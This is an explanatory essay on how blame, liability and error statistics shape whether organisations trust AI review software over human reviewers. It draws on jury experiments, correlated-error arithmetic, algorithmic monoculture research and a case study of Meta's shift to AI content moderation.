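A larger experiment shows how much protection a doctor gets by agreeing with software. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,202 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably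 careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support improved a doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose improved it by 0.29. Both effects are modest, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6. Still, agreement with the software counted for at least as much as agreement with normal medical practice. An earlier American experiment with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found that the same two factors protected doctors.

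Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed people in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. Among 248 German physicians, the AI's support raised ratings of the doctor by about 0.75 points when the doctor gave the non-standard dose, but by only 0.24 points, which could be chance, when the doctor gave the standard one. Among 1,358 other Germans, the AI's support clearly raised ratings for the standard dose, by 0.30 points, but hardly changed them for the non-standard one. Agreeing with the AI never seemed to hurt the doctor, but how much it helped depended on who was judging.

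Public officials may get no such protection. In two American surveys with a total of 2,765 respondents, researchers described a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had decided alone. In others, the judge had either followed a recommendation for probation or overruled one for prison, made by an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

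Respondents blamed the judge more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9% of the scale, and more for overruling it, by 6%. They also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this didn't reduce the blame on the judge. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. In a third survey, of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could have been due to chance. The surveys therefore give little reason to think that software raises or lowers the blame a judge gets.

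Following the algorithm's advice may have failed to protect the judge from blame partly because some respondents thought the judge had given up a duty. As one put it, "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that this perception accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, though they warned that the estimate was fragile. When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most put about a third more blame on the judge than those who trusted experts least.

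Radiologists are blamed far more than judges for overruling software, and the reason isn't obvious. Perhaps people think a brain bleed was there to be seen on the scan, whereas nobody could have known what a defendant would do. If so, a moderator who overrules a flag on a plainly violent video would be blamed far more than one who decides that an ambiguous message isn't a real threat.

Judges may believe that software protects them from blame even if it doesn't. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive a recommendation based on a risk score. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a defendant reoffends. A school therapist described a similar pressure towards caution, telling *The New Yorker* that liability would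 make it hard to overrule software that had rated a pupil as possibly suicidal. In both cases, expected blame gives people a reason to agree with the software, whatever they think of the case.

### What a manager stands to gain and lose

Managers, rather than the people who read scans or approve commands, usually choose the system, and they get less credit when it works than blame when it fails. A manager gets little thanks for software that stops thousands more harmful posts, because the people it protects never find out. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites research in which people spread responsibility for good events among more people than responsibility for bad ones. The experiments by Bigman and colleagues suggest that the credit shrinks further when an algorithm did the work.

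A failure happens on a specific date, harms specific people, and sometimes leads to lawsuits, such as those against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It also leaves records that identify who approved the system.

The ten-million-post example shows how this can set a manager's interests against the users'. Leaving false alarms aside, software is the better choice in that example only if a harmful post that nobody read counts more than about 9% as much as one that a reviewer cleared.

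A threat does the same harm to its recipient whether a reviewer cleared it or nobody read it, so the two failures should count equally. But a manager could easily get less than 9% as much blame for an unread post as for one wrongly approved, because "we can't read everything" is a better excuse than "our system approved it". If each miss by software brought twice as much blame as a miss by a moderator, the break-even point would rise to 20%. A manager could then have a good personal reason to reject software that cuts public failures by 89%.

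Managers may also be more exposed to blame when they delegate to software instead of a person. Hidalgo and colleagues told people about advertisements that had caused public outrage and had been created by either a marketer or an AI system. People put more of the responsibility on the company when the creator was an AI. The researchers point out that managers delegate work partly so that someone else will take the blame if it goes wrong, and that AI can remove this "firewall". They expect this to discourage cautious managers from using AI.

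Bigman and colleagues found that people held a company less responsible when its algorithm discriminated than when a person did. This can be true alongside Hidalgo and colleagues' finding, because they asked people to choose between the creator and the company, and a company can get a larger share of the blame even when the total is smaller. A manager whose job is at stake may care more about the share than about the total.

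In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Politicians may therefore pass up a policy that does more good than harm if only the people it harms will notice.

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials protect themselves from blame. Some try to win the public argument after a failure. Others arrange beforehand for somebody else to be responsible, for example by hiring a contractor. Officials can also choose the procedure that is easiest to defend, which may mean following a rulebook to the letter, doing what every similar organisation does, or not offering a risky service at all.

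Platforms can avoid blame for automated review in similar ways. A platform can buy its classifier from a supplier and blame the supplier, or add a human approver who has too little time to disagree. It can also decide not to scan private messages, so that there is no record of it examining a threat and letting it through.

Fear of blame can also encourage managers to use software. Once most banks screen card payments automatically, a manager whose bank doesn't will have to explain why when a fraud gets through. A manager who already uses software and fears a public miss can lower the threshold for flagging. The system then flags more harmless posts and accounts, but complaints from the people affected are less likely to reach the news. The effect of this fear depends on which failure the manager would be blamed for, which may not be the most harmful one.

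### How professionals react to a failure

Field studies show that a single bad outcome can change what professionals do. Choudhry and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2006) studied Ontario doctors who treated patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can cause strokes. Warfarin prevents many of those strokes but can cause serious bleeding. After a doctor's patient had a major bleed on warfarin, the odds that the doctor would prescribe it to later patients fell by 21%, with a range of uncertainty from almost no change to a 38% drop. When a patient not taking warfarin had a stroke, the doctor's prescribing didn't change significantly.

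The doctors reacted to harm from a treatment they had given, but not to harm that a treatment might have prevented. A manager who reacted the same way would drop review software after it cleared a dangerous post, but would not adopt it after a dangerous post went unread. The parallel is loose, since most of these bleeds never became public and the doctors may have acted more from distress than from fear of blame.

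Publicity played a much larger part in the case of Peter Connelly, a toddler who died in London in 2007 after months of abuse. Social workers, doctors and police had all seen him. When the case became national news in November 2008, newspapers campaigned for sackings, and the council dismissed its head of children's services. The Court of Appeal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. In the year from April 2009, councils in England made over a third more applications to take children into care than in the year before. Child protection resembles a review queue because staff assess many reports and act on a few. The publicity apparently made councils across the country lower their threshold for acting. The rise in applications doesn't show whether councils had been too cautious before or became too quick to act afterwards, and people still disagree about this.

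Judges have reacted to publicity too. In 2016 Aaron Persky, a California judge, gave a Stanford student a six-month jail sentence for sexual assault, and campaigners set out to remove Persky from office. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso studied six California counties and found that sentences suddenly became much harsher when the campaign began. Persky's sentence was lawful and the other judges had no part in it, but they seem to have responded to the campaign against him.

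All these people changed their own decisions after a human decision went wrong. There is very little evidence about whether organisations adopt or drop review software because of a visible error. Most researchers studying reactions to AI ask the public for opinions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12% on experiments within surveys. A review of attitudes was unlikely to include many studies of organisations' behaviour, but the blame experiments didn't study it either. Their participants rated fictional drivers, doctors and recruiters, and none of the experiments followed a manager who had to decide whether to keep a system.

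The known cases of organisations abandoning software are hard to interpret. Amazon scrapped a recruitment algorithm that had marked down women's applications, but says it never used the tool to choose candidates. After years of criticism over accuracy and racial bias, several American jurisdictions ended or declined contracts with the companies behind COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen. No single error explains their decisions.

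Such cases are also a biased sample. Newspapers report it when a city cancels a contract after a scandal, but they may have nothing to report when a company retrains its model after a failure and carries on. A fair test would have to start with organisations that use similar software, record which ones suffered a publicised failure, and compare how many with and without such a failure still used the software a year or two later.

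## When a single error justifies a strong reaction

An organisation may have reasons besides fear of blame to drop its review software after one public mistake. One mistake can be a sign of many others, and good average accuracy can hide serious failures for particular people. Simple arithmetic shows when these concerns justify a strong reaction.

### Errors that come in clusters

Correlated errors are mistakes that occur together because the same system judges many cases. Suppose a reviewer judges n cases and gets each one wrong with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between errors on any two cases, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Each case adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the error count, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of cases adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The total is

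variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In 1,000 cases, people who err independently 2% of the time make 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Software with a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.1 between errors on any two cases makes only 10 errors on average, but its standard deviation is about 32.

An error count can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of 10 means many batches with no errors and a few with very many. In one standard model with these figures (the beta-binomial), about 65% of batches contain no errors and about one in 40 contains more than 100. The independent human reviewers would almost never make more than 40 errors in a batch. With a correlation of 0.1, the software's standard deviation stays at about three times its average, however large the batch.

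The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and applying it to every pair of cases is unrealistic, since a flaw in handling one kind of post may not affect other kinds. But a correlation of only 0.001 would make the software's error count as variable as the people's.

Whether the variability matters depends on how the harm adds up. If every error does the same harm, the software halves the expected harm and the clustering makes no difference. But errors can do more harm when they arrive together, because an appeals team that can reverse 40 wrongful suspensions in a day may be unable to reverse 300. A large organisation or a regulator answers for the whole batch, so it can reasonably accept a somewhat higher average error rate to avoid a disaster. A user with a single post in the queue has less reason to accept that trade, because their own risk is 1% with the software and 2% with people, regardless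 of how the errors cluster.

Insurers also distinguish isolated AI failures from widespread ones. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. In 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for losses from generative AI, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026).

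### What one miss reveals

Correlation also makes a single error more informative. If someone checks one random case from the batch of 1,000 and finds an error, the chance that any other case is wrong is then p + ρ(1 − p). For the software that is 10.9%, so the checker should expect about 109 other errors in the batch. For the independent human reviewers it is still 2%, or about 20 other errors. A single error therefore justifies much more alarm about the software, even though the software is better on average.

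How people found the error also matters. If they search the whole batch until they find one, they learn only that the batch contains at least one error. In the same model, such batches contain about 29 errors on average.

One error can also change an estimate of the whole system. Suppose 5% of review systems are faulty. A sound system misses 1% of blatant cases and a faulty one misses 20%. An inspector tests a system on one blatant case, and it misses. By Bayes' rule,

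P(faulty | miss) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 51%.

One missed blatant case can raise the probability that a review system is faulty from 5% to about 51%. It would then take about 14 catches in a row to bring that probability back to 5%, because even a faulty system catches most blatant cases. So people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly aren't necessarily biased.

A news story about a miss is weaker evidence than an inspector's test. In the ten-million-post example, the software has 90% recall and 10 of its misses become public. With 80% recall, 20 would. At least one miss would almost certainly become public in either case, so a single story is almost no help in telling which system the platform has. The number of stories is more useful. Twenty public misses are about 48 times as likely with 80% recall as with 90% if the chance of discovery is the same in both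 cases, but outsiders rarely know whether it is.

The right reaction also depends on how much someone has already seen. A person who has watched software get 8 of 10 cases right, and has no other evidence, might estimate its accuracy at 80%. One more error should lower that estimate to 8 out of 11, or 73%. An operator who has checked 1,000 cases and found 800 correct should barely change that estimate after one more error. Users can therefore be right to change their minds more than the operator does when a miss becomes public.

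In experiments, people often change their minds too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. After seeing how it performed, participants moved their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

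When an AI was overconfident, participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) adjusted their trust more after a wrong answer than after a right one, with estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. Their stronger reaction to errors was sensible, because a confident mistake is the clearest sign of overconfidence.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined how people responded to an AI's next recommendation after the AI had contradicted something they were nearly certain of. They changed their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations shrank the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. None of these experiments involved a public failure with a victim, so they don't show that people underreact to such failures.

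### Better on average, worse for some

An average can improve while one group of users fares worse. Suppose a platform receives 9,000 harmful posts in English and 1,000 in another language. Its moderators have 80% recall in both. New software has 95% recall in English and 50% in the other language.

| Harmful posts missed | People | Software | Software for English, people for the other language |
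|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,800 | 450 | 450 |
| Other language | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **950** | **650** |

The software raises overall recall from 80% to 90.5%, but speakers of the second language see two and a half times as many misses as before. They would be right to distrust it, and the better average doesn't address their complaint. But their complaint doesn't justify dropping the software for everyone, because using it only for English gives fewer misses than using it for both languages or neither.

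The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested on tweets did particularly badly in non-European languages, although English wasn't their best language. When the team simulated moderators working through ranked tweets at the staffing levels platforms had reported, English, French and German users saw meaningfully less hate speech, while tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. Some of this difference comes from how platforms allocate staff. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points to a further weakness with people who mix languages or write one language in another's script, whose posts most safety evaluations leave out.

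A group can also be absent from the training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a rare group that makes up a share p of the population. A random training sample of N cases contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)^N. If the group is one case in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. Software trained on a sample that misses the group could be highly accurate overall and wrong about almost everyone in the group. One error involving a member would then be strong evidence that the software is unreliable for the whole group, though it would reveal very little about the software's accuracy for everyone else.

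Software can make fewer errors than people and still do more harm if more of its errors are severe. Suppose people miss 98 minor cases and 2 severe ones, while software misses 45 minor and 5 severe. The software makes half as many errors. But if a severe miss does 100 times the harm of a minor one, the people's errors do as much harm as 298 minor misses, and the software's do as much as 545. The software does more harm whenever a severe miss is worse than about 18 minor ones.

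Reviewers don't automatically focus on the worst cases. In their audit of Twitter in 2022, Tonneau and colleagues found that the platform was no more likely to remove violent hate speech than other hate speech, although violent tweets were so rare that the audit could have missed a modest difference. Twitter used both software and people, so the result can't be attributed to either alone.

One severe error doesn't show that software makes such errors more often than people do. Someone has to count them to find out, and severe cases are rare. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) note in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that if a serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital must review about 1,000 cases to expect even 10 examples. They recommend setting a separate, stricter limit for serious errors before the audit begins.

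### When everyone uses the same software

When one reviewer misjudges someone, that person can often try another, such as a second doctor or a different platform, but this helps less if both reviewers use the same software. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms with shared parts, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group of organisations can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for any one of them alone.

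Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often commercial systems fail on the same cases. They used eleven datasets of speech, faces and text, with three systems tested on each. On one set of spoken digits, the systems' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9%. Joint failures exceeded the rate expected from independent errors on every dataset.

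Upgrades did little for the people whom every system failed. When one of the three systems improved, on average only 10% of its gains came on cases that the other two also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. In one year, Amazon's sentiment analysis software corrected 78 cases that all three systems had failed on and introduced 78 new failures of the same kind.

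Buying from different suppliers helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, but the trend suggests that better ones may share more of their mistakes.

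The cause of joint failures is harder to establish. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people, while building on the same underlying model had mixed effects. Some joint failures occur because certain cases are hard. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and which models and questions they include.

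In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan say they think critics exaggerate the harm of firms sharing an algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and sharing changes only who those ten are. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effect of ninety.

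Their first point applies poorly to review queues, because platforms don't have a fixed number of posts to approve. Software flags every post that scores above a threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds, a person is more likely to be approved by at least one algorithm if the algorithms differ. If one classifier wrongly flags a user's harmless posts, that user could lose accounts on every platform that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan's second point is more relevant here, since correcting that one classifier could restore all the accounts.

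### When conditions change

An error rate describes the cases it was measured on. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites software that predicted which emergency patients would need hospital admission. The software relied on details such as breathing rate and how patients arrived, and it became less accurate when COVID-19 changed both. An error soon after such a change deserves more attention than the old error rate would suggest, because that rate may no longer apply.

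People can also adapt to the system. Someone who finds a kind of post that the software misses can post more like it and tell others until the operator fixes the gap. With a team of moderators, the next post may reach someone who judges it differently. A public miss can therefore raise the future miss rate by showing people a gap, even if the miss itself was a fluke. This is a stronger reason to correct the software quickly than to abandon it, because people can also learn the habits and written rules of human moderators.

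### Human reviewers fail together too

The comparison so far assumes that human reviewers make errors independently, which makes them look better than they are. Moderators share a rulebook and training, so one badly worded rule can lead a whole team to make the same mistake. In the example with 1,000 cases, a correlation of just 0.05 between reviewers' errors would raise their standard deviation to about 32, the same as the software's. The reviewers would still make twice as many errors on average.

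Mammography provides a rough test of whether readers' errors are independent. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which single radiologists caught 73% of cancers. If two readers missed cancers independently, together they would miss 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%, and catch 93%. Pairs of readers who discussed their disagreements caught 85%. Part of the shortfall may be because some readers were talked out of correct suspicions, but much of it is probably because readers tended to miss the same cancers.

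Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two specialists on 656 images of skin lesions. The specialists' results clustered even more than the models' did. But the models' joint failures were concentrated among patients with dark skin, where both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The specialists' clustering didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

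Errors caused by fatigue are also linked, because a tired reviewer handles many cases in a row. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. For one group of scans, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.15% in daytime and 0.23% overnight, which is about 50% higher but still low. The same review notes that other findings on after-hours errors are inconsistent.

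People and software can still catch each other's errors if they miss different cases. Jiang and colleagues tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had both missed at an earlier screening. The models detected most of these cancers (83% and 80%), though a smaller share than of other cancers (90% and 87%).

That benefit shrinks when one reviewer sees the other's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model listed all of a doctor's suggested diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. In another trial, wrong advice from a model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

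Going back to human review can also do more damage than the original error. In the ten-million-post example, 10,000 harmful posts get through with software. If people read the million highest-ranked posts instead, 60,000 get through, with about the same number of false alarms. Switching back would let fewer harmful posts through only if the software's recall fell from 90% to below 40%. Human review can still do better in a single faulty category, as it did for the second language, so it may be worth sending that category to people and keeping the rest automated.

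### Did the error rate already predict it?

Quality engineers distinguish two sources of variation, and Feng and colleagues apply the distinction to medical software. Common-cause variation is the ordinary error expected from a system's specifications, so it needs no new explanation. Special-cause variation comes from something unexpected, such as a new hospital policy or a bug like the one that doubled Meta's false alarms, and it calls for an investigation.

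A control chart is the usual tool for distinguishing ordinary variation from a change in the error rate. If a platform has averaged 10 public misses a week and the misses are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A common rule sets the alarm three standard deviations above the average, which here is just under 20. A week with 25 misses would therefore need explaining, but 14 would be within the normal range. If errors are correlated, bad weeks occur more often, so the operator should base the limit on the variation in past weeks rather than the square root.

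Counting public misses is slow, though, and it doesn't show what a single miss means. An operator can test software more directly by running the same version on other cases. Suppose the published miss rate for threats is 10%, and the software misses a threat that ends in an injury. The operator first checks that the 10% figure covers threats of this kind and language. It then collects 100 new threats of the same kind and runs them through the software.

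If the published rate is right, the software should miss about 10 of them, and it would miss 20 or more only about once in 500 such tests. If it misses 11, the injury, however terrible, came from an error that was already expected under the published rate. If it misses 60, the original miss has exposed a gap between the published rate and how the software performs on these cases, and a strong reaction is justified even if nobody else has been hurt.

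Before running the test, the operator has to define which threats count as "the same kind" as the one that was missed. Near-copies of that threat will almost all get through, so testing only those would make any miss look like a gap. But a sample drawn from all threats could hide a real gap. Outsiders may reasonably want someone other than the operator to choose the cases.

When the test finds only ordinary error, moving the threshold after each miss tends to make the system more erratic without making it better. The public may still decide that missing 10% of threats is unacceptable and that the system must improve, but the reason for improving it was just as good before anyone was hurt.

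## Meta's move from human moderators to AI

Outsiders can tell whether a public mistake fits a system's usual error rate only if the operator publishes that rate. Meta first published a worldwide error rate for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025. Three months later it announced plans to hand much of its human moderators' work to AI. Meta says its newer AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, but users, employees and campaigners have kept complaining, and not all about the same thing.

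### Fewer wrongful removals, more harmful posts

Meta's changes began in December 2024, when Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that its error rates were too high and that it too often took down harmless posts, as Nightingale recounts in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. The next month Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and dropped some of its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. It also cut back on proactive enforcement, in which software looks for violations before anyone reports them. Meta kept this up for illegal content and the most severe harms, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but for lesser violations it would mostly wait for a user to report them.

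Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 as in the previous quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%. But removals also fell, by as much as 50% according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The digital rights group SMEX argued that Meta was making fewer mistakes mainly because it was looking for fewer violations.

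That argument explains the first cut better than the second. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 200 of them wrongly. If it removes half as many with the same accuracy, it makes 100 wrongful removals, which is still one in five. Cutting wrongful removals by 75% would leave 50 out of 500, or one in ten, so the platform would also have to judge posts better. Meta published no precision figures for this period, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing fewer posts and how much from judging them better.

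In 2025, Meta's software found less abuse by itself. Social Media Today reported that proactive detection fell by 12% for bullying and 7% for hateful conduct in the first quarter, and that the drop for bullying had reached 20% by the third. Meta said that part of the early decline came from scaling back automated detection where it raised many false alarms.

Meta's closest measure of the violations it misses is prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. TechRound reports that the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, or about one extra view in every 10,000. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, and Meta kept changing its explanation.

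| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Rose to about 0.09% | Partly, filters tuned to cut wrongful removals |
| Q2 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Rose to 0.19–0.20% | Largely, new reviewer training that changed how staff label samples |
| Q4 2025 | Fell to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
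| Q2 2026 | Rose to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta itself linked the rises in the first half of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes, so there was a trade-off, but its size is harder to establish. The new labelling makes figures from before and after the third quarter hard to compare, and a war or an attack can put more violent footage in people's feeds even if the software works as well as before. Prevalence is also based on views, so a threat that only its target reads barely affects the figure.

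The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found over 97% of them before anyone complained. That percentage covers only the material Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of all such content on its platforms that Meta found.

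In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Such an increase could leave Meta's prevalence figures unchanged, because Meta counts only content that breaks its current rules, which it had loosened.

### One removal in ten

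Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contained the first worldwide error figures. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, including posts and comments. Meta removed less than 1% of this content, and removed less than 0.1% of it by mistake. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake.

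Both numbers measure the same errors. The 0.1% is a share of everything people posted, nearly all of which was harmless and never at risk of removal, while the one in ten is a share of what Meta took down. The lower number is more relevant to someone deciding whether it is safe to post a holiday photograph, and the higher one to someone whose photograph has just been removed.

Nightingale, writing for the conservative site The Post Millennial, also reported 36.5 million false alarms on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, attributing the counts to Meta. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* has a chart for such counts, but the company's written summary of the quarter gave only percentages. The counts are consistent with those percentages. If fewer than 10% of Facebook removals were wrong, 36.5 million mistakes would mean more than 365 million removals. The same calculation for Instagram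 gives about 125 million.

That makes at least 490 million removals and 52.7 million mistakes. For removals to be under 1% of all content and mistakes under 0.1%, people must have posted at least 53 billion items, and "hundreds of billions" is well above that. This doesn't confirm the exact counts, but the mistakes clearly number in the tens of millions. They average about 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

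To estimate precision, Meta samples content it has acted on, in several languages, and has people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company turns precision into a count of mistakes. Meta multiplies the error share for each kind of harm by the number of removals for that harm, then adds up the results.

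Spam makes up most of Facebook's removals, so it dominates the overall precision figure. Suppose Facebook removes 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with 75% precision. Overall precision is 91.6%. Applying that figure to the violence and incitement posts would suggest about 675,000 wrongful removals, but the actual number would be 2 million. The precision figures are invented, but spam's share of Meta's removals is about that high. An overall precision of 91% therefore mostly reflects spam, and it may be badly wrong for political posts.

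The precision figure has other limits. It covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement actions. It measures content, so it doesn't show how often Meta wrongly disables accounts. A deleted comment counts as much as a deleted advertisement that a shop depended on. Meta's labellers also apply Meta's rules, so they count a removal as correct if the post broke a rule, even a bad one.

An average over three months can also hide a very bad week. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug raised the number of false alarms by over 100% for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. The extra errors were correlated, since one bug caused them all. Meta gave no dates and didn't describe the bug. If wrongful removals doubled for one week at the previous quarter's pace, Meta would have taken down an extra 4 million harmless items. The quarter's total would have risen by only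 about 8%, and Facebook's precision would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

### The plan to replace reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would bring in more advanced AI over the next few years. It would deploy each system only after seeing it "consistently perform better than our current methods". It would also rely less on outside contractors, including Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still write the rules, test the systems and make the riskiest decisions.

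Meta's best early result was for adult sexual solicitation. The AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams, and its rate of mistakes was more than 60% lower. Changing a threshold wouldn't improve both figures, so the AI must be better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, at least on the posts tested.

The claims about scams are harder to assess. Meta said one system found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught, but it didn't say how many attempts there were in total or how many harmless messages the system stopped. Another system helped cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. In a broader test, a third reduced views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations by 7%, which is the least impressive figure but the closest to a measure of what users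 saw.

Meta's move to AI moderation was meant to take years, but AI was already doing half of the company's content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of review tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. Sources told the newspaper that the main motive was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied this and cited quality as the reason.

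### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta cited two averages as evidence of quality. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its newer systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. As with sexual solicitation, the systems seem to make fewer mistakes while also catching more violations, which a changed threshold alone wouldn't explain. These gains are far smaller than those for solicitation, but companies tend to announce their best early tests, so the averages are probably a better guide to the whole rollout.

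How much of an improvement Meta's AI systems are depends on what share of violations human reviewers found, which Meta hasn't disclosed. Finding 10% more violations would cut the number missed by only a tenth if reviewers find half of all violations, but by a much larger share if they already find most.

| Violations that people find | Violations that AI finds | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|
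| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 80% | 88% | 40% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

The word "mistakes" is ambiguous too. If it means wrongful removals, and people make 100 of them for every 900 correct removals, then the AI would make 87 for every 990. About 8% of the AI's removals would still be wrong, compared with 10% under human review, and few users would notice the difference.

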